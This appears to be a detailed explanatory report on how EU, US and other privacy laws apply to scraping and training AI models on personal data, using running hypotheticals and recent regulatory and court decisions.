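The main European law on training data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a chatbot on a web crawl that includes the falconry club's page about Ines Okonjo and a local news story about a baker's heart surgery. The company needs a legal ground for using each page. It also has to limit what it collects, inform people and let them object. To use the news story, it must also meet a stricter test, because the story concerns someone's health.

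### When the regulation applies

The GDPR covers almost anything a company does with personal data on a computer, including downloading, cleaning and storing it, so the Lyon company's duties begin with the crawl, before training. Because the company is established in France, it owes these duties to Okonjo in Dallas as well as to the baker. The regulation also applies to companies with no European office if they use the data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the EU, or monitoring what those people do there. It protects only living people, so it doesn't cover dead Americans' social security numbers in C4.

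In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. Under the draft, a developer that trains on a dataset someone else scraped is in principle responsible for its own use of the data, and the scraper is responsible for the scraping. If the Lyon company hires a firm to scrape on its instructions, the company will generally be responsible for both.

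The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, and no final version seems to exist yet. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts only small changes.

The GDPR has no general exemption for information that is already public. According to the draft, posting personal data on an open web page is not consent to scraping, and neither is the absence of a robots.txt file. Whether people made the information public themselves still matters, but only as one factor in the tests below.

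### The three steps of legitimate interest

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is impractical for a web crawl because the developer can't identify and ask everyone in it. Most private developers rely instead on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. Opinion 28/2024, which the EDPB adopted in December 2024, explains how these conditions apply to AI models, and the draft guidelines apply them to scraping.

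The company must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. A developer who doesn't yet know how a general-purpose model will be used should at least describe the aim, for example by saying whether it is commercial or scientific.

The use of personal data must then be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would work equally well. Blurring the faces in ImageNet made classifiers slightly less accurate, so a developer could argue that blurring does not work equally well and is therefore not required. The draft does not say how much accuracy a developer must be willing to lose. Training on phone numbers is harder to justify than training on names, since a chatbot can learn about history from text with the numbers removed.

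Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB asks how sensitive the data is, how much of it there is, what could happen to people as a result and what they could reasonably expect. It gives examples at both extremes:

- If a freely accessible platform has no ban on scraping and warns its users that others may scrape their content, they can reasonably expect developers to train on it.
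- If a platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests to keep scrapers out and states that it does not allow AI training, its users cannot reasonably expect it.
- A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra safeguards, cannot rely on legitimate interest.
- A text developer will generally pass if it uses only freely accessible content that people have clearly made public themselves, leaves out protected copyright material, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easy for people to use their rights.

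An ordinary web crawl falls between the last two examples. The baker did not publish the story about her surgery, and Okonjo may not know that the club posted her picture. Many sites ban scraping only in their terms of service, which few visitors read, and the examples don't settle what visitors to such sites can expect.

If the interests of the people in the data outweigh the company's, extra safeguards can still change the result. The draft suggests leaving out pages that require a login and public directories of people's addresses. The phone lists and voter rolls that auditors found in C4 are similar to those directories.

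### Collecting only what is needed

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The EDPB accepts that a developer may train on very large amounts of data, but expects an assessment before scraping starts. The table lists the draft's main measures and their probable effects on a web crawl.

| Stage | Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Consider synthetic data instead | Useful for narrow tasks, but hard to use for a whole chatbot |
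| Before | Set precise collection criteria | Leaves out languages and topics the model does not need |
| Before | Map and inventory the data | Difficult for a live crawl, easier for an existing archive |
| Before | Filter out categories such as bank transactions and locations | Works best where a site keeps them in separate files |
| Before | Exclude sites that typically hold such data, such as social networks for minors | Misses children's pictures on ordinary sites, where CommonPool's auditors found most of them |
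| Before | Exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping | Removed about 8% of the English tokens from the Apertus corpus |
| During and after | Remove phone numbers, social security numbers and similar items with patterns | Leaves names and descriptions, and patterns often flag the wrong strings |
| During and after | Replace real data with synthetic data where feasible | Can make true statements false |
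| During and after | Anonymise where feasible, or otherwise pseudonymise | Depends on what the remaining text reveals |

A dataset audit can help with the inventory and show how well the filters worked. The draft also recommends recording when the data was scraped and checking random samples for factual accuracy, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

The difference between the two measures in the last row matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Pseudonymised data has had its direct identifiers replaced, but someone with additional information can still link it to a person. In July 2026 the EDPB also adopted guidelines on anonymisation. According to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), from Iceland's Data Protection Authority, data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something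 about an individual.

By that test, "[NAME] flies Juno at Dallas airport" is very probably still personal data, because someone could identify Okonjo from the remaining words. A developer who masks names and numbers should therefore treat the result as safer, but still as personal data subject to all the other duties.

Whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. The new guidelines take account of this ruling, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) by Malta's regulator, the IDPC. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the key, the records may not be personal data for a developer who has no realistic way to identify the patients. Pseudonymising a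 web crawl rarely has this effect, because a developer can usually find the original pages by searching for the text.

### Telling people and letting them object

A company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person it describes normally has to notify that person within a month. Article 14 makes an exception if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must then publish the notice instead, including where the data came from.

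In the EDPB's example of the exception, a developer collects twenty years of forum and social media posts by thousands or millions of people. The developer can publish a notice on its website instead of writing to each person, but it also excludes pages that directly identify people, and few web crawls do that. A developer who collects two years of posts by 5,000 named members of a closed group, along with their email addresses, has to write to each member. The Lyon company's crawl is much closer in size to the first example, but it contains many names and addresses.

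Under Article 21, people can object to uses of their data based on legitimate interest, for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons that override their interests. The EDPB recommends also letting people opt out before collection starts, without giving a reason.

The company can delete Okonjo's pages if she objects before training, but afterwards it may only be able to block certain outputs until it trains its next model. She may not learn of the crawl in time, so her right to object depends in practice on how soon and how visibly the company publishes its notice.

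### Health, religion and other special categories

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data unless one of its exceptions applies. The special categories are data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Children's data is not on the list, although companies must give children's interests particular weight in the balancing test. Article 10 sets separate rules for criminal records.

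A photograph of a face becomes biometric data in this sense only when someone processes it with technology that can identify the person. An auditor who just counts faces is therefore in a much easier legal position than one who matches them to names.

One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It might cover a politician's post about her party, but not a newspaper's story about the baker's surgery. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's highest court also held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole set of data under the prohibition if a company collects the items together and cannot separate them. A strict reading of this ruling would make almost any large web crawl unlawful, because such crawls contain sensitive details like those auditors found in Japanese web text.

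The EDPB offers a possible way out, based on a 2019 case about search engines, *GC and Others*. The court ruled there that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant acting on people's requests. The draft allows a developer to use similar reasoning if four conditions hold:

1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
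2. The sensitive data is incidental and residual, and the developer did not mean to collect it.
3. The developer would find it difficult or impossible to tell how much sensitive data the collection includes, and so to prevent its collection.
4. The developer does what it can to stop the data from spreading.

To meet the fourth condition, the developer has to filter before collection, delete sensitive data immediately after collecting or finding it, test the model's resistance to extraction, and monitor and filter the model's output. If the baker writes to the developer about the news story, and her request plausibly shows that the story concerns her health, the developer should delete it.

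The comparison with search engines is open to doubt, because a search engine can remove a link to the baker's story in minutes, while a developer may have to retrain a model. The third condition also becomes harder to meet as detectors improve. A company that can afford to run a language model over its whole corpus will struggle to argue that it had no way to find medical details, and under the draft, developers should keep up with the best available techniques.

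Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the draft with recognizing that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but argues that the draft's requirements don't always reflect these limits. The US privacy group EPIC has asked the EDPB to go further.

### Whether a model contains personal data

How far the GDPR applies after training depends on whether the model contains personal data. In 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models do not store any, because they break text into tokens and learn numerical relationships between them. On this view, a model can output a person's details without storing them. A company would have to respond to complaints about outputs, but nobody could demand that it give access to the model's weights or correct them.

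The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use any reasonably likely means to extract personal data about people in the training data, or obtain it by asking the model ordinary questions. The developer has to document this for each model.

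The experiments on memorisation support the EDPB's approach. Models reproduced Enron email addresses far more often when the addresses appeared many times in the training data, which is hard to explain if the models contained nothing about those people. A model can therefore contain personal data about some people in a corpus but not others. In a copyright case in November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. Copyright law uses a different test, but the court faced the same technical argument about numerical weights.

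Whether a model is anonymous also affects anyone who uses one that another company trained unlawfully. According to the opinion, a company should make reasonable checks on how the developer trained a model before deploying it. If the model is anonymous, the developer's breach doesn't make later use of it unlawful. If it isn't, the breach may make later use unlawful, and authorities can order the developer to delete the data it processed unlawfully or, in serious cases, the whole dataset or the model.

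### What courts and regulators have decided

Most of the known decisions concern a few large companies. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data before identifying a legal ground. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. Earlier in 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts. X agreed not to use posts collected between early May and the start of August.

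In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a preliminary examination, the court accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for the training. It gave weight to users' ability to object and to Meta's plan to leave out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. For sensitive data about other people, it used reasoning similar to that in *GC and Others*.

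The ruling is encouraging for developers who filter their data, but it came from urgent proceedings, in which courts examine the evidence less fully. Meta could also notify its users in its apps. A company that crawls the falconry club's website has no such way to notify Okonjo.

Regulators exert much of their influence before any formal decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of many technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launching them in Europe. The number of these discussions about AI rose significantly, partly because of generative AI. The regulator can ask for changes while a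 company can still clean its data, but the public usually cannot see what it asked for or check the result.

### The proposed AI clause

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI on personal data. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the clause in its April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Similar language was back by 21 May, as Tar and Newman (2026) report in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. The Council agreed on its position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

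According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's text would add an Article 88bis stating that developers and users of AI may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Sensitive data could remain in training data only if it was incidental and residual. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

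This resembles the EDPB's draft, but it would give developers a firmer basis than a comparison with search engines. However, it could discourage audits, because the duty to delete starts when a company finds something. A regulator could counter this by treating a reasonable search as part of the safeguards.

The Council also rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had opposed that change, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council instead added an article on pseudonymisation, under which coded data is not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. If that recipient passes the data to someone who can, it counts as personal data again. A developer who buys coded medical records would therefore need to consider, before sharing them,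 whether the new recipient could identify the patients.

Supporters want simpler rules and lower costs. White quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, who expects the package to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The clause would also settle a legal dispute over whether companies can train on the basis of legitimate interest, which many already do without being sure it is allowed.

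The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that under it, AI companies' profits would generally outweigh people's rights, even for people who were never customers and for posts written decades ago. It expects the largest American companies to benefit most because they hold the most data. It also argues that the clause's safeguards add nothing because the GDPR already contains them. ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation, objected to an earlier leaked version in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

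The clause's effect depends largely on whether the balancing test still applies. noyb reads the clause as making AI uses automatically lawful, whereas Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh people's interests, because the clause refers to the existing rule. His reading fits that reference better, but a court could take the clause as a sign that lawmakers had already decided the balance in favour of AI, so noyb's concern is reasonable. noyb is mostly right about the safeguards. They appear to add only a right to object to AI uses whatever the legal ground, whereas the present right covers only some grounds.

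noyb also writes that Germany supported the Council's position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's reported complaints were about matters such as trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote doesn't show that it opposes the AI clause.

The European Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate a common text with the Council. Until that text takes effect, the Lyon company has to follow the present GDPR.

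### The public summary of training data

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, including openly released ones, to publish a summary of the content used to train each model. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

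In its template, the Commission asks providers to name the large public datasets they used, say whether they trained on their users' data, and list the websites that supplied the most scraped content. Most companies are asked to list the top 10% of domains, and small companies can list fewer. The summaries that the AI Accountability Lab reviewed in August 2026 did not name any domains.

Even a complete summary would not say how many names, faces or medical details the data contains, and a small newspaper's site might fall below the 10% cut-off. The baker would learn more if the company followed the EDPB's advice on GDPR notices and published a searchable list of the domains and pages it scraped, with dates. She could then look up the newspaper's story about her and ask the company to delete it.

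## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The rules for training data come from state privacy laws, separate laws on biometrics and children, and a federal regulator that acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. The biggest difference from Europe is that most state privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information. If Ines Okonjo lived in California, a company that trained on the falconry club's page might have no duties to her under the state's privacy law, while the Lyon company has duties under the GDPR.

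### What counts as publicly available

California's privacy act covers companies that do business in the state and either have annual revenue above about $25 million or deal in large amounts of personal information. It covers a large company that trains on a dataset, but usually not the university group that built it. Oregon's act has no revenue threshold and covers non-profits as well as businesses, generally if they handle the data of at least 100,000 residents.

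The California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2025), a proposal to narrow the exemption, sets out the three kinds of information that California treats as publicly available:

- government records that an authority lawfully released
- information that a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made public, or that comes from widely distributed media
- information passed on by someone to whom the person disclosed it, unless the person restricted the audience

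Oregon's exemption is similar to the first two.

The news photograph of the student at a queer event is very probably exempt, because a news site is widely distributed media. It remains exempt even though the caption mentions the event, because California does not treat publicly available information as sensitive. Hong and colleagues argue that "widely distributed media" covers journalism and similar publications, rather than everything a search engine can find. A newspaper meets this narrower definition, though a family blog might not.

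If a hacker stole an identity card from a bank and posted it, the card is still personal information because it fits none of the three kinds. The answer is less clear if a landlord posted a tenant's card, because the tenant gave it to the landlord and may never have restricted who could see it. If someone steals a dataset containing such cards, the developer may have to notify people whose contact details it does not have.

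The designer's CV was copied to an image host. If she had published it on her own website, a company can say that she made it public. If she had sent it to a recruiter who uploaded it, the company would have to rely on the third kind. The image host's page often doesn't show which happened, so it is unclear what the company could base a reasonable belief on.

Hong and colleagues go further and argue that nobody who scrapes indiscriminately can have a reasonable basis for believing that people made their information public, because a crawler cannot judge what they intended. No court seems to have adopted this argument. The argument is persuasive for image hosts but weaker for newspapers, where the source supports the exemption. A developer relying on the exemption should therefore record which site each item came from and not expect the exemption to cover a whole crawl.

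They also suggest that Californians could still have public information deleted. The statute appears not to allow this, because the right to deletion applies to personal information, which is defined to exclude publicly available information. The right also covers only information that a company collected from the person, so the designer might be unable to have her CV deleted even if it were not exempt. They further suggest that information can lose the exemption when a company uses it for a new purpose. California's original act had such a condition, but legislators removed it in 2019.

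The bill would have removed the third kind and allowed publicly available information to count as sensitive. It stalled in committee in August 2026.

Since 2025, California's privacy act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it, a question Europeans still argue about. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* notes that training data often comes from public sources that US privacy laws exempt. A model that repeats only exempt information would presumably be outside the act.

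### Faces and voices

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get a person's written consent before it collects a "scan of hand or face geometry" or a voiceprint. The law has no general exemption for public information. People can sue without showing harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Since August 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. A company that extracted faceprints of 10,000 Illinois residents from a dataset without consent could still owe them $10 million to $50 million.

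Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes photographs. Companies have argued that the exclusion also covers anything computed from a photograph, but courts have mostly disagreed. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Illinois held that a face template made from a photograph can be a biometric identifier. A similar case over Facebook's photo tagging ended in a $650 million settlement. By the same reasoning, a speaker embedding computed from a podcast recording is probably a voiceprint if it can identify the speaker, although the recording itself is not.

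IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset led to well-known lawsuits over training data. IBM released it in 2019 to help make face recognition fairer. It contained about a million Flickr photographs, with measurements of the faces in them. Two Illinois residents sued IBM and companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon. In 2020 a judge allowed most of the claims against IBM to proceed, but no court seems to have ruled on whether IBM broke the law.

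Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022 because the judge found that what they did with the dataset had not happened primarily in Illinois. A developer in Seattle may therefore escape liability for a scan that would be unlawful in Chicago.

### When the audit itself collects biometrics

An auditor who checks a dataset for faces may have to scan them, and getting written consent from strangers first is impractical. Courts have disagreed about whether scanning faces without consent violates Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. In *Colombo v. YouTube* (2023), a federal judge in California allowed a suit over a tool that blurs faces in videos to proceed. He held that the act can cover a scan of face geometry even if the scan does not identify anyone.

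A year later, in *Zellmer v. Meta*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the data must be able to identify a person. The plaintiff did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook had turned his face into a string of numbers to compare with its users' faces. The court found that these numbers could not identify him and ruled for Meta.

*Zellmer* helps an auditor who runs a face detector and keeps only the bounding boxes. It helps less if the auditor stores face or speaker embeddings to count distinct people, because those embeddings are meant to recognise the same person again. Some toolkits combine detection with recognition and may compute embeddings the auditor never asked for, so it is worth turning recognition off. The ruling doesn't bind Illinois state courts, and the Illinois Supreme Court does not seem to have decided the point.

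University auditors may have another defence. The Illinois act exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal banking privacy law, and several judges have applied the exemption to universities because they handle student loans.

California's privacy law exempts public information, but not biometric information that a company collects without the person's knowledge. A face image or voice recording counts as biometric information only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to establish identity. A developer training a face recogniser on scraped photographs would therefore lose the exemption, but one training a plant classifier on the same photographs would not.

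Texas changed its biometric law from January 2026. Having a picture of someone on the internet no longer counts as that person's consent unless they put it there. But the law now also exempts training and evaluating AI systems that are not used to identify particular people, an exemption that should cover many audits.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from the web and sells a search engine that matches faces to them, mainly to police. It argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech allowed it to analyse public pictures. An Illinois judge rejected that defence in 2021.

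Clearview has reached two settlements that let it stay in business. In the first, with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022, it agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database, and to stop serving Illinois state and local agencies for five years. In March 2025 a federal judge approved the second, which settled claims by people in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so these people are to share the value of a 23% stake in the company, then estimated at about $52 million.

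Regulators abroad have ruled against Clearview AI but struggled to enforce their decisions. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, and the Italian, Greek and French authorities had each fined it €20 million. The United Kingdom fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled that fine because it thought UK law did not apply, but a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back.

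These cases show that a privacy claim over public photographs can succeed. They are weaker evidence of how a court would treat a developer who trains an image generator on the same pictures, because Clearview's purpose was to identify people.

### Children's data

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to those that know a user is a child. As Hong and colleagues point out, the rule covers information collected *from* children, which a scraper cannot distinguish from information *about* them. If a parent posts their child's birth certificate on a blog, a developer who scrapes it has probably not collected anything from the child.

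The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, updated its rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now covers faceprints and voiceprints. The FTC also said that a children's service needs separate consent from parents before it gives a child's data to another company to train AI. This requirement matters to developers who buy data from apps or games.

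Oregon treats all personal data about a known child as sensitive and requires consent to use it. Hong and colleagues conclude that developers cannot avoid the consent requirement by scraping the data from a public site. That is doubtful, because Oregon defines sensitive data as a type of personal data, and its definition of personal data excludes publicly available information. Their conclusion is more likely to hold for a child's picture posted by a relative or a school, since the child did not make it public.

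### Orders to delete models

The FTC can require a company to delete a model as well as the data used to develop it. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It also combined faces from users' photographs with faces from public datasets to develop face recognition. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face embeddings it had made without consent, and any models developed with users' photographs or those embeddings. The order could cover a model even if much of its training data came from elsewhere.

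Later settlements used the same remedy:

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collecting children's data in a diet app without parents' consent | The data and algorithms derived from it |
| Ring | 2023 | Letting staff view customers' home videos, and training on them without consent | Certain videos and the models derived from them |
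| Rite Aid | 2023 | Using face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | The images and algorithms derived from them |

In all these cases, the people affected were the company's own customers, users or shoppers. None of the orders dealt with a general web crawl, where the company has usually not broken a promise to the people in the data. The orders are still a reason to keep records of which data went into which model. Without such records, a company that has to remove one source may be unable to show that any of its models was trained without it.

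### California's disclosure law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It covers systems released since 2022, including free ones, and applies to companies of any size. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the summary must address 12 topics, including the datasets' sources, any cleaning done to them, and whether they contain personal information.

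The law uses the definition of personal information in the state's privacy act, which excludes publicly available information. A developer who trained only on newspaper articles could truthfully say that the dataset contained no personal information, even if the articles named millions of people.

The large companies have not gone that far, but their answers are vague. In *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI writes that it takes steps to reduce personal information and that some of its data "may include" it. The law firm Goodwin compares this with Anthropic's disclosure in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic describes personal information as "incidentally" present and mentions tools that obscure sensitive data, as well as later training that makes the model less likely to output personal information. QuillBot, a smaller company,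 is slightly more specific in *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information*. It says that software replaces some sensitive fields in web text and user data before training, and that its staff remove any personal information they encounter in the data they label.

None of these statements gives a count, names a detector or reports an error rate. Anthropic gives a similar answer about aggregate consumer information, saying that its data may include it if the sources do. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that the law requires developers to say whether the information is there, so the company should have looked. The same objection applies to personal information, which a developer could check for by having someone read a few hundred random documents.

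Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The Knight Institute argued in a brief supporting the law that courts should review factual disclosures about products less strictly than other compelled speech (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

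An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The duty to publish remains in force while the case is pending. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

More detail might not be enough. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that a list of contents leaves out why a developer included them. For example, the public does not know how companies' crawlers select pages. Orr also objects that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a tidy story, which hides the points where someone could have decided differently.

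This is a good criticism of a summary that names a privacy filter without giving its threshold or explaining why the developer accepted that it would miss some personal information. But Orr underrates how much a plain description of the contents could help people whose information is in the data. With a list of scraped pages, Okonjo could ask for the falconry club's page to be removed without knowing why the company chose it, but AB 2013 does not require such a list.

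### Five other countries

| Country | Can a developer use public web data without consent? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | A purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate |
| South Korea | Yes, for a legitimate interest | That interest must clearly outweigh people's rights |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for a legitimate interest | No less intrusive method would work |
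| Brazil | Sometimes | Respect for the purpose and good faith behind the publication |
| Canada | Usually not under federal law | Exceptions for listed sources, such as phone directories |

**Singapore** comes closest to the American approach. Its regulator's general guidance allows a company to keep using data that was public when the company collected it, even if the data is no longer public. A developer could therefore keep using the designer's CV after she took it down, so the date of collection is worth recording.

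**South Korea's** regulator published guidance in July 2024 that accepts legitimate interest as a basis for training on public data. Earlier that year, after inspecting several large AI companies, it had recommended removing identifiers such as resident registration numbers before training. It also planned to give companies the addresses of web pages that exposed such numbers. The addresses would help a developer more than a pattern search alone, because the developer could exclude whole pages before downloading them.

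**The United Kingdom** kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In December 2024 its regulator concluded that legitimate interest was the only legal basis realistically available for training on scraped data. The regulator expects developers to explain why they could not get the data another way, such as by licensing it from publishers who had told people how their data would be used. A 2025 reform of UK data law did not exempt AI training.

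**Brazil** allows some use of public data without consent, but the context in which someone published it still matters. In July 2024 its regulator ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilian users' public posts, partly because of the risk to children. The regulator lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out the accounts of people under 18.

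**Canada's** federal law generally requires consent, and its exceptions for public information come from a short list written before social media. In 2021 the federal regulator and three provincial ones found that Clearview could not rely on such exceptions for scraped photographs. An Alberta court upheld that province's order against Clearview in May 2025, but also ruled that Alberta's list of exceptions was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression. The judge was concerned that the rule would restrict ordinary search engines as well as face recognition, so Alberta now has to find a way to allow search engines without also allowing face recognition.
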